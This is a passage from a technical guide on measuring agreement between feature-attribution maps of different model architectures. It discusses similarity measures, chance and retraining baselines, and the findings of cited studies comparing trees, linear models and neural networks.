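If the attributions are non-negative, none of the products in the cosine can be negative, so even unrelated vectors get a fairly high score. Suppose each model's attributions are the absolute values of independent Gaussian noise. With many features, the cosine approaches

$$\frac{(E|X|)^2}{E[X^2]} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

where $X$ is a standard normal variable. A cosine of 0.64 between two heat maps may therefore be no evidence of agreement. With signed noise, positive and negative products cancel and the cosine averages 0. Taking absolute values creates the problem.

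Pearson correlation removes this floor by subtracting each vector's average before computing the cosine:

$$r = \cos(a - \bar{a},\; b - \bar{b})$$

Pearson correlation averages 0 for unrelated vectors. For the absolute attributions of A and B, it is 0.85, compared with a cosine similarity of 0.91. It does not solve the problem of dominant features and may make it more visible. Removing *gripping* lowers the correlation to 0.22.

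Subtracting the average also has a drawback. Adding a constant to every attribution in one model doesn't change the Pearson correlation, so the correlation barely reflects whether attributions are concentrated or nearly even. Model D's attributions are almost flat, yet their correlation with A's is 0.91, higher than the correlation between A and B. D is further from A than B is by both cosine similarity, which is 0.75 for A and D, and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

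Pearson correlation also depends on how many irrelevant features the input contains. If the six words are part of a 200-word review and both models give the other 194 words zero attribution, the correlation rises from 0.85 to 0.91 because the shared zeros count as agreement. Cosine similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence do not change.

For signed attributions, cosine similarity is generally better than Pearson correlation, because zero means "no contribution" and Pearson correlation shifts that zero by subtracting the mean. For heat maps without negative values, Pearson correlation is safer, preferably alongside a measure sensitive to how concentrated the attributions are.

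Jensen-Shannon divergence can also make unrelated maps look similar. The same unrelated Gaussian noise maps have a divergence of only about 0.20 bits, out of a maximum of 1, so an analyst who reports one minus the divergence would get a "similarity" of 0.80.

### From the attention debate to comparing heat maps

Attention weights already form a distribution, so Jensen-Shannon divergence was a natural choice for researchers debating whether attention explains predictions. For each text, Jain and Wallace used an optimiser to search for attention weights with the largest possible divergence from the originals, while keeping the total variation distance between the old and new predictions within 0.01 for classification tasks. On many texts, the divergence came close to its upper limit of 0.69 in natural logarithms. The main exception was hospital notes that the model had classified as showing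 diabetes, perhaps because a few telling words decide those cases.

Critics questioned what a divergence near the limit established. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the optimiser set the attention weights separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. They also found that retraining with a different random seed alone could change the weights a great deal on some texts. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added that we can't tell whether a high divergence reflects a genuine alternative or an artificial one without knowing which explanations are plausible for the dataset. The same caution applies to comparing two architectures, whose attributions may diverge because the input contains several clues that are each sufficient for the prediction.

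In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Jensen-Shannon divergence and Pearson correlation to compare attention weights with gradients and integrated gradients. They used these measures in place of Kendall's coefficient because noise at the bottom of the ranking made the rank correlation misleading. They compared a standard LSTM with one trained to keep its internal representations of different words distinct. On average, attention agreed better with gradients in the modified LSTM on both measures.

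Pearson correlation and Jensen-Shannon divergence sometimes gave conflicting results. On tweets about drug side effects, Pearson correlation with gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.80, which suggests better agreement, but divergence also rose, from 0.08 to 0.12, which suggests worse agreement. This may be because attention became more concentrated, with the share on the words sufficient for the prediction rising from 28% to 76%. Concentration can raise both measures, because agreement on a few dominant words increases Pearson correlation and spread-out distributions cannot diverge much.

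Work on images shows the same kind of conflict between different architectures. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared ResNet-50 (a CNN), a vision transformer and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence with a running memory. They stretched each heat map to the size of the image, set negative values to zero, applied min-max scaling and divided by the sum. On chest X-rays, the two measures reversed the order of the pairs:

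| Pair on chest X-rays | One minus the divergence | Pearson correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 and Vision Mamba | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| ResNet-50 and vision transformer | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Each network also had its own attribution method, so neither column isolates the effect of architecture.

Stefani and colleagues found a sharper conflict between measures when they compared Vision Mamba's maps with a radiologist's gaze on the same X-rays. One minus the divergence was 0.82, the highest of any model, but Pearson correlation was −0.01. They conclude that the model's maps highlight the right regions but with the wrong intensities. These scores are not enough to support that conclusion, because unrelated noise gives almost the same pair, 0.80 and 0. Two maps that both spread their weight widely would score about as well on divergence without emphasizing the same regions. Their advice to report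 both measures is sound, since the divergence alone would have made the agreement look strong.

Researchers also use the divergence to choose which images to examine. In *Exploring Complementarity and Explainability in CNNs for Periocular Verification Across Acquisition Distances*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez Diaz and colleagues (2025) computed it between the LIME heat maps of three CNNs that recognise people from the area around the eye, then displayed the images with the lowest and highest average divergence. The images with the lowest divergence often showed people wearing glasses, which all three networks had apparently learned to ignore.

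They computed the divergence separately for each image. Averaging the maps first could have hidden disagreement, since the divergence between two average maps is never larger than the average divergence between the individual pairs. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) averages first because it compares how one model treats different groups of patients, which contain different images.

*Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) used the divergence in the same way to find the photographs on which models' maps differed most. It compared CLIP, a model that links images with text, with versions of CLIP trained to resist small malicious changes to an image. The maps show which parts of a photograph help match it to the brain activity of a person looking at it. In the selected examples, standard CLIP tended to spread its attribution into the background, while the robust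 versions concentrated more on objects. All the models have the same transformer design, so the differences come from training. The images were picked for their high divergence, so they do not represent the typical case.

A reader who saw only the value of the Jensen-Shannon divergence here would wrongly think that the models agreed. The divergence equals the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two distributions, where entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its weight. Entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 N$ for $N$ pixels, and the maps in this study averaged about 99% of that limit. For maps of 224 by 224 pixels, the average divergence could therefore be at most about 0.16 bits, however different the maps were. Yet the top 1% of pixels in CLIP's maps and the robust versions' maps had an average intersection over union below 0.1. The divergence can still rank the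 images by disagreement.

### The measures side by side

The table gives the scores for the film review on the measures from this section and the previous two. For the five divergences and distances, 0 means identical and higher values mean less agreement. For all the others, 1 means identical.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | What it ignores |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Spearman, absolute values | 0.71 | 1.00 | Sizes, signs |
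| Spearman, signed values | 0.77 | 0.43 | Sizes |
| Kendall, absolute values | 0.47 | 1.00 | Sizes, signs |
| Kendall, signed values | 0.60 | 0.47 | Sizes |
| Weighted Kendall, absolute values | 0.66 | 1.00 | Sizes, signs |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 0.92 | 1.00 | Sizes, signs |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.50 | 1.00 | Sizes, signs, order within the top 2, all other features |
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | Sizes, signs, order within the top 3, all other features |
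| Top-3 Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | The same as top-3 overlap |
| Top-3 rank agreement | 0.33 | 1.00 | Sizes, signs, all other features |
| Top-3 sign agreement | 1.00 | 0.67 | Sizes, order within the top 3, all other features |
| Top-3 signed rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.67 | Sizes, all other features |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, first model to second (bits) | 0.34 | 0 | Signs, overall scale, nearness |
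| Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.084 | 0 | Signs, overall scale, nearness |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.29 | 0 | Signs, overall scale, nearness |
| Total variation distance | 0.24 | 0 | Signs, overall scale, nearness |
| Earth mover's distance (word positions) | 0.24 | 0 | Signs, overall scale |
| Cosine, signed values | 0.91 | 0.61 | Overall scale, nearness |
| Cosine, absolute values | 0.91 | 1.00 | Signs, overall scale, nearness |
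| Pearson, signed values | 0.95 | 0.58 | Overall scale, average level, nearness |
| Pearson, absolute values | 0.85 | 1.00 | Signs, overall scale, average level, nearness |

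## Judging a similarity score against chance and retraining

Suppose a CNN's and a transformer's heat maps have an average correlation of 0.5. Two CNNs that differ only in their random seed might score 0.52, in which case changing the architecture made almost no difference. Or the two models' maps of completely different photographs might score 0.45, in which case 0.5 is hardly evidence of agreement. An analyst therefore needs a lower reference level $L$, for attributions with nothing relevant in common, and an upper reference level $U$, for models that differ only by chance. The position of the cross-architecture score $s$ between them is

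$$\text{position} = \frac{s - L}{U - L}$$

| Score | Lower level | Upper level | Position |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The formula also works for divergences, where the upper level of similarity is the smaller number. If the two levels are close together, a small error in any of the three numbers changes the position a lot, and the analyst should probably choose another measure.

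### Shuffled features and unrelated inputs

For the simplest lower level, the analyst randomly shuffles one model's attributions among the features of the same input, recomputes the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The average of these scores gives the chance level for any measure, including top-k overlap and the cosine of non-negative maps, without a formula. If $r$ of $N$ shuffles score at least as high as the real pair, the p-value is $(r+1)/(N+1)$.

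For images, shuffling pixels gives too low a baseline, because heat maps often highlight the centre, where photographers tend to put the subject. If a pattern common to all maps accounts for 40% of the variance in each, and the rest is unrelated, maps of different images have an average correlation of 0.4, whereas shuffling the pixels would give an average of 0.

Shuffling also destroys the smoothness of heat maps. Like the ordinary p-value for a rank correlation, it treats neighbouring pixels as independent, so even a tiny correlation can look significant.

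Pairing the CNN's map of one image with the transformer's map of another gives a chance baseline that preserves the maps' centre bias and smoothness. Pairs from the same class give a stricter baseline than pairs from different classes. For tabular data, pairing different customers accounts for the possibility that both models rely on income for nearly everyone. If the cross-architecture score is no higher than this baseline, the models may still share general preferences, but the score provides no evidence that they agree about individual customers.

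*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses a stricter baseline for rankings. Instead of comparing two fully random rankings, it compares two noisy copies of a shared ranking. With eight features and the paper's central noise setting, each copy has an average Kendall correlation of 0.72 with the shared ranking. The paper reports that disagreement over the top three features often approaches this baseline, which is much less alarming than disagreement at the level of random rankings. However, the researchers chose the noise setting to match the variability they observed, which accounts for some of the closeness.

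### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Two models' maps of the same image can also look alike because the attribution method copies the image into both. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced randomisation tests for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tests check whether a network's heat maps change when it loses what it has learned. They tested Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks for images of handwritten digits and clothing.

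In the main test, they replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the next layer, and so on until the whole network was random. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others unchanged. For a separate test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. They compared the original and new maps of the same image using four measures: Spearman's coefficient for absolute values, Spearman's coefficient for signed values, SSIM (which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast), and the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

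Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation of absolute values remained high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

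This happens because the method multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the reference. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a picture of a digit are white, the rest are black, and the reference is black. Every black pixel then gets an attribution of zero in any network. If two networks have unrelated gradients, Spearman's coefficient averages 0 for their signed attributions but is 0.98 for the absolute values.

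A CNN and a transformer could therefore score 0.98 on digits without having learned anything. To measure this similarity, the analyst can compare an untrained CNN with an untrained transformer on the same images and use the score as a baseline. It also helps to compare networks trained on shuffled labels, because their weights come from real training.

This lower level must be computed on the same kind of data and with the same measure as the score. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that after randomisation, the SSIM of integrated gradients on images was roughly twice as high with multiplication by the input as without it. For a BERT model that classified film-review sentences, the median cosine was close to 0 either way. They explain that summing attributions over a word's embedding lets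 positive and negative values cancel. The choice of measure also contributes to the contrast, since Spearman's coefficient on the images fell to about 0 as soon as the last layer was randomised.

Partially damaging a network is a good way to test a similarity measure. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) added noise to 5%, 10% and 30% of a network's layers, or trained it with the same percentages of wrong labels. Its consistency score for explanations fell further as the damage increased. A measure that does not change in such a test is unlikely to detect a real difference between architectures.

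*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using randomised networks as a standard comparison for all kinds of explanations. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to human emotions because the analysis did not correct for multiple testing. The harder cases, according to the paper, are effects that are well above chance but no larger than those a randomised network produces. A comparison with shuffled features would miss these cases. When several baselines are available, it is therefore prudent to compare the similarity score with the highest one.

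### Retrained copies and repeated runs

For the upper level, the analyst trains each architecture several times with different random seeds and compares the copies with each other. Their similarity score is usually well below 1, partly because training can settle on either of two features that carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the example of a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP may rank income first in about half and the ratio first in the rest. The paper found unstable rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets.

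Retraining a model can even change the sign of a feature's attribution. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) plotted the gradients of nine retrained models for the same input and found that some features counted for the prediction in one model and against it in another.

Watson and colleagues measured the effect of retraining by testing whether a simple classifier could tell two copies' attributions apart. Besides the random seed and the order of the data, they varied the dropout rate, which is the share of neurons that training switches off at random. If $M$ is the classifier's accuracy, their consistency score is

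$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

averaged over pairs of copies. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

| Model and data | Attribution method | Consistency |
|---|---|---:|
| Support vector machine, digits | SHAP | 0.94 |
| Small CNN, digits | SHAP | 0.03 |
| ResNet18, digits | SHAP | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 |

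Watson and colleagues suggest that the randomness of deep learning explains the contrast with the support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Combining three DenseNet-121 networks raised consistency only slightly, to 0.34.

The copies' attributions could still be correlated despite these low scores. If retraining added the same faint spot to the corner of every map, the original and retrained maps would correlate almost perfectly, yet the classifier could always distinguish them, so consistency would be 0. Two models whose maps were unrelated on each image but had the same overall distribution would score 1. A consistency of 0.33 therefore cannot be the upper level for a correlation. The analyst has to compare retrained copies using the same measure that is used to compare the two architectures.

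The random sampling in SHAP estimates also adds variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* filled in missing features from samples of 50 or 100 background rows. Disagreement over the top three features remained high even with a fixed model and prediction confidence above 90%. An analyst can measure this noise by explaining the same model twice with different samples, and can reduce it by using a larger sample. Using the same background rows for both architectures also helps, provided the retrained copies use them too.

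### Correcting for unreliable measurement

If retraining changes attributions at random, it also lowers the correlation between architectures. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this kind of problem in 1904. Let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between the two architectures, and let $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$ be the average correlations between copies of each one, called their reliabilities. The corrected correlation is

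$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}}$$

Each copy's attribution vector is the average over all possible retrainings plus a random deviation. If the deviations of the two architectures are independent, they add nothing to the covariance between the vectors but increase the variance of each. Dividing by the square root corrects for that extra variance.

For example, if the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.6 and the observed correlation is 0.5, the corrected correlation is $0.5/\sqrt{0.48} \approx 0.72$. This estimates how well the average attributions of many CNNs would correlate with those of many transformers. The uncorrected 0.5 is more relevant to somebody choosing between a particular CNN and a particular transformer.

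The correction equals the position formula when the lower level is 0 and the upper level is $\sqrt{r_{AA}\, r_{BB}}$. If maps of unrelated images correlate at 0.2, the position is only 0.61, which is lower than the corrected score because the correction counts a shared centre bias as agreement. Subtracting each model's average map from its individual maps before calculating any correlations removes most of this bias.

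The correction is designed for Pearson correlation, works approximately for Spearman's, and does not suit overlaps or divergences. The corrected correlation can exceed 1 when the analyst estimates the reliabilities from too few copies. In that case the data are too noisy for a precise answer, and rounding down to 1 would hide that.

### Two hundred copies of a language model

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) show how low reliability can be. They fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French transformer, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. Only the random seed changed between runs, which affected the order of the training texts, dropout, and the initial weights of the final classification layers. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no random sampling.

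To rule out differences in quality, they also selected groups of copies whose accuracy did not differ significantly. They then compared the copies' attributions for two short texts that every copy classified as news.

| Copies | Accuracy | Correlation, text 1 | Correlation, text 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 200 | 93.1–96.6% | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 with the closest accuracy | 95.0–95.7% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
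| 50 most accurate | 95.7–96.6% | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Filtering for accuracy made little difference. For one article about a parliamentary motion, two copies of the model emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasised nouns such as "parties" and "government". A logistic regression on 19 linguistic features always gave the same explanation but was only 88.9% accurate.

If another architecture also had a reliability of 0.15 on the first text, the highest cross-architecture correlation one could expect would be 0.15, even if the two architectures led to identical attributions on average. Averaging the attributions of $m$ copies raises the reliability from $r$ to $mr/(1 + (m-1)r)$, so ten copies would raise 0.15 to 0.64. The study's main weakness is that it reports correlations for only two texts. All the copies also shared the same pretrained weights, and copies trained from scratch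 might differ more.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, investigated what reliability depends on. They fine-tuned 200 copies of CamemBERT for French and RoBERTa, a similar model, for English. They again kept only copies with statistically equal accuracy and texts on which these copies agreed. They then correlated each copy's attributions with the average across the other copies.

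In the simplest task, one class of sentences contained the name "John" and the other contained "James". Stability was almost perfect, because the copies put nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words lowered stability slightly. Replacing "James" with a random word lowered stability in that class to about 0.7, since an attribution method cannot highlight the absence of "John".

Random attributions would score about 0 on this measure, but that may be too low a baseline for the class without a name. Loncour and colleagues noticed that the most relevant words in that class tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replaced word. Every sentence had ten words, so part of the 0.7 score could come from attributions favouring certain positions. Comparing attributions for different sentences would show how large that part is.

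The type of task had the largest effect on how stable the attributions were, with stability differing between classifying abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics and classifying articles as news or opinion. Loncour and colleagues think the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary explains the difference, but the texts also differed in length and language. Reliability measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the upper level on another.

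The two studies' results are on different scales. Correlating each copy with an average gives a higher number than correlating copies with each other, because averaging removes noise. With many copies, the correlation with the average is roughly the square root of the mean pairwise correlation. A stability of 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.49, and the pairwise correlation of 0.15 for the first French text corresponds to a stability of about 0.38.

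### Keeping only unchanged predictions

Another possible benchmark is how much a model's attributions change when the input changes slightly. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested this for three CNNs and a vision transformer on about 70,000 images. They rotated, shifted or brightened the images, added noise, or compressed them as JPEGs. They compared attributions only if the model's top class stayed the same, since a different prediction should have a different explanation, and reported the share of images that passed this filter.

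| Method, ImageNet | Reported Spearman score | Spearman's coefficient | Top-100 Jaccard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* rescales the Spearman coefficient so that random orderings score 0.5, according to its supplement. The composite scores in the paper add up only if the reported Spearman values are already on this scale. LIME's 0.58 therefore corresponds to a coefficient of 0.16, which is weak support for the paper's claim that LIME preserves the ranking comparatively well.

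The filter removed most of the data. On ImageNet, between 36% and 73% of images kept their top class after rotation or noise, depending on the model. For the other three changes, the share was below 0.1%. This is implausibly low for moderate JPEG compression, and it conflicts with the paper's statement that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, because 0.1% of the 40,000 images is 40. The suite also compares maps pixel by pixel, so the score for rotation falls even if the highlighted region follows the rotated object perfectly. The results for noise are therefore the safest to use.

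The choice of attribution method affected the composite score more than the architecture did. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients differed by about 0.2, while architectures compared under the same method differed by at most 0.09. However, the suite compares each model only with itself, so two architectures could be equally stable and still highlight different regions.

### Averaging over inputs and models

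An average score of 0.5 could mean two models agree moderately on every input, or score 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the rest. Reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles along with the mean distinguishes these cases. Where possible, each input's score should also be compared with reference levels for that input. In Bogaert and colleagues' data, a cross-architecture correlation of 0.15 would match the agreement between retrained copies on the first text but fall far below it on the second.

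More inputs cannot make up for too few models. Comparing five CNNs with five transformers on 10,000 images produces 250,000 scores, but they come from only ten trained models. If scores vary across images with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average score for one pair of models is 0.002. That standard error applies only to this particular pair, and retraining either model could easily shift the average by 0.05.

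A test of whether architecture matters should treat each model as one observation. The analyst calculates how much higher the average score is for pairs of models with the same architecture than for pairs with different architectures, then reassigns the architecture labels among the models and recalculates the difference. With two architectures and three models of each, there are only 10 ways to divide the models, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1. Four models of each allow 35 divisions and a minimum of about 0.03. The test cannot be done with only one model of each.

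Comparing a CNN and a transformer only on inputs where they predict the same class also affects the reference levels. These inputs are probably easier than average, and retrained copies of a model may have more similar attributions on them too. The analyst should therefore calculate the upper level on the same inputs and report what share of the data they represent. The models can still predict the same class with very different confidence, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest also excluding inputs where confidence changes by more than a set amount.

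## What comparisons between architectures have found

If two models give the same score to every possible input, their exact SHAP values and integrated gradients are identical, because both methods depend only on the function a model computes. Trained models rarely agree this completely. Usually they have similar accuracy or give the same label to a particular input, and neither guarantees similar attributions.

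Models that make nearly the same predictions can have different attributions, partly because attribution methods also run a model on inputs that never occur in the data. SHAP and LIME use inputs with parts missing, and integrated gradients uses blends of the input and the reference. For example, two models can agree on every real customer but disagree about a customer whose income is missing. The retrained networks of Müller and colleagues gave almost the same probabilities on held-out data, with an average Jensen-Shannon distance of at most 0.03 out of 1, but their attributions were often very different.

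Researchers call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. The models' attributions might differ even more if the models also differ in design.

### Tree ensembles and linear models

Thackshanaramana compared tree ensembles and linear models, two types of model that are common for tabular data. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Thackshanaramana trained a logistic regression (a linear model) and four tree ensembles on each of 24 datasets, which had between 4 and 856 features. Three of the ensembles, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, use boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The fourth, a random forest, averages the predictions of trees trained separately.

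The analysis included only the test inputs that all five models labelled the same way, 68% of the total on average. With ten pairs of models per input, this gave 93,510 comparisons of SHAP values.

| Pair of models | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---:|
| Two boosting models | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and a boosting model | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and a tree ensemble | 0.40 to 0.43 |

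Average agreement across all comparisons was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. Agreement also depends on the algorithm within a model type. Replacing one boosting model with a random forest lowers agreement by about 0.12, and replacing the random forest with logistic regression lowers it by about 0.19 more.

Thackshanaramana treats a correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement. By that standard, 35.4% of all pairs disagreed, including 55.6% of pairs with logistic regression. These two figures imply a disagreement rate of about 22% between tree ensembles, so even analysts who use only tree ensembles will often get conflicting rankings. In 77% of pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, but only 8% of pairs had no top-three feature in common.

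The defendant mentioned earlier, whom two models rated high-risk for different main reasons, comes from the COMPAS dataset. In XGBoost, prior convictions account for 38% of the attribution and age for 24%. In logistic regression, age accounts for 42% and prior convictions for 29%, so the top two features are the same but in reverse order. Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 for this defendant, but the correlation calculated from the weights listed in the paper is 0.66, which would not count as substantial disagreement.

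A second case compares two models that use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For 200 people whom both models classified the same way, XGBoost consistently gave more weight to marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression gave more weight to years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore flag only the logistic regression. That might be a mistake, because the relationship column has categories such as "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost could be getting the same information from that column.

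The way the analyst coded the columns could also explain some of the difference. If the analyst gave each occupation an arbitrary number, a linear model could make little use of it, but a tree could still split the occupations into useful groups. Years of education, sex and age all work well as single numbers, which fits this explanation.

### Interactions as a possible cause

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between trees and linear models to interactions, which occur when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For a linear model with independent features, as mentioned earlier, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is its weight times its deviation from the average:

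$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[X_j])$$

In a linear model, learning the value of feature $j$ replaces its average with its actual value, which changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are already known. The weighted average of this change over all subsets therefore equals that amount, so the attribution for education, for example, cannot depend on experience.

Suppose an applicant's true score is years of education multiplied by years of experience, and both average 10 in the population. A tree ensemble learns this product, and a linear model learns the closest linear approximation, which gives both features a weight of 10. One applicant has 16 years of education and 5 years of experience.

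| | Tree ensemble | Linear model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score for the average applicant | 100 | 100 |
| Attribution for education | +45 | +60 |
| Attribution for experience | −65 | −50 |
| Score for this applicant | 80 | 110 |

With a cut-off of 70, both models accept the applicant, but experience has the larger attribution in the tree ensemble and education has the larger one in the linear model.

This is a plausible mechanism, but Thackshanaramana goes further and offers a proof that the gap persists however much data the models receive. One half of the proof argues that two tree ensembles that give the same labels end up with the same SHAP values, because SHAP depends only on the function. The other half argues that a tree ensemble and a linear model that give the same labels do not:

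$$\rho_{\text{tree, tree}} \to 1, \qquad \rho_{\text{tree, linear}} \le 1 - c\,|\alpha|$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the interaction and $c$ is a positive constant.

The two halves conflict. The argument that two tree ensembles have the same SHAP values does not depend on their being trees, so it would also apply to the tree ensemble and the linear model. The conflict disappears if the SHAP values explain scores, as in the example above, because models that assign the same labels can assign different scores. But then two tree ensembles that agree on labels can also have different attributions.

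The theorem also states that the gap vanishes if there are no interactions, which is incorrect. Accident risk might be high for young and old drivers and low for those in between. A tree can learn this curve from age alone, while a linear model may give age a weight near zero. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give the SHAP formula for additive models, which fit a separate curve $h_j$ to each feature and add up the results:

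$$\phi_j = h_j(x_j) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_j\bigl(x_j^{(i)}\bigr)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ rows of the dataset. An additive model can represent curves but not interactions, so an analyst could add one to the comparison. If the additive model agreed with the trees much better than the linear model did, curves would explain more of the gap than interactions.

Thackshanaramana notes, as evidence for interactions, that agreement falls as the number of features rises. The average correlation between trees and logistic regression is 0.29 on datasets with more than 50 features. The share of pairs with a correlation below 0.5 is 12% on a banknote dataset with 4 features and 61% on a text dataset with 856. But rank correlation over all features also tends to fall when most of them hardly matter. Top-k overlap, corrected for chance, would better test whether high-dimensional data produce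 more disagreement about the important features.

### How much of the gap comes from the type of model

To rule out random variation in training, Thackshanaramana fixed the training data on 20 datasets and compared XGBoost with logistic regression, and XGBoost with itself under different random seeds. The correlation was 0.37 between XGBoost and logistic regression, and exactly 1.000 between XGBoost models trained with different seeds. Thackshanaramana regards this contrast as the study's central result.

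A score of exactly 1.000 suggests that the retrained models were identical. With XGBoost's default settings, every tree uses all the rows and all the columns, so changing the seed has no effect. The paper states that the main study used default settings but does not say whether this control did too. Logistic regression also scored 1.000 against itself, as expected, because its training problem has a single best solution.

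The control shows that random seeds did not cause the gap, but it compares a model with its own duplicate. The agreement of 0.68 between different tree ensembles in the main study is a more useful reference level, and the gap measured against it is about 0.3 instead of 0.63. Training XGBoost on random samples of the rows would provide another reference level.

The main study also used different SHAP estimators for the two types of model. It explained the tree ensembles with TreeSHAP, which computes attributions from the trees' structure, and logistic regression with KernelSHAP, using 1,000 samples. Sampling noise was small, with a variance of 0.007 compared with 0.145 between models, but the estimators can also differ systematically. TreeSHAP commonly estimates the effect of a missing feature from the paths that training rows took through the trees, while KernelSHAP fills in the feature's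 value from background rows. They can also explain different outputs, such as a raw score and a probability. Using KernelSHAP with the same background rows for all five models would have avoided this problem.

When Thackshanaramana used LIME for both types on five of the datasets, the gap was much smaller:

| Method | Two tree ensembles | Tree ensemble and logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
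| SHAP, 24 datasets | 0.676 | 0.415 | 0.261 |
| LIME, 5 datasets | 0.658 | 0.580 | 0.078 |

Thackshanaramana explains that LIME's linear approximation smooths out some of the difference. This is probably part of the reason, but the table does not separate its effect from other causes. The five datasets have 5 to 20 features, and the SHAP gap may be smaller on them too. Without SHAP results for these datasets, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.261 depends on the estimator.

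Some evidence favours a real difference between the types. Thackshanaramana tried six linear models with different training objectives and penalties on large weights. Their average correlations were 0.76 to 0.83 with each other and 0.39 to 0.47 with trees. The main gap was statistically significant on 23 of the 24 datasets. The estimators are unlikely to have produced all of this, but logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the tree ensembles, so some of its attributions may differ because it had learned less from the data.

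### Neural networks and trees

The same study included a smaller comparison that added neural networks. The last column of the table gives the correlations after Spearman's correction for unreliable measurement, using the within-type correlations as the reliabilities.

| Types compared | Mean Spearman correlation | Share below 0.5 | Corrected correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% | |
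| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% | |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% | |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% | 0.68 |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% | 0.75 |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% | 0.81 |

Explanations from different neural networks agree with each other only slightly better than they agree with explanations from tree ensembles. Switching from one neural network to another is therefore likely to change the explanation almost as much as switching to a tree ensemble. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this complicates the claim that model type is what matters.

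The uncorrected scores also seem to contradict the explanation based on interactions. Neural networks can represent interactions, so they should agree with trees better than linear models do, but their correlation with trees is slightly lower. The correction reverses this ranking because neural networks vary so much among themselves. Their attributions, averaged over many training runs, may well resemble those of trees more closely than linear models' attributions do. The corrected figures are rough, since the within-type scores partly compare different algorithms, such as XGBoost and random forests, instead of retrained copies of the same model.

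### Image networks

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared heat maps from models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They used 1,367 images and six pretrained CNNs: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, a ResNet trained on unlabelled images. They froze each network and trained only a few new layers on top, called a head, to turn its output into a rating. Each network had ten heads, trained with different seeds and splits of the images.

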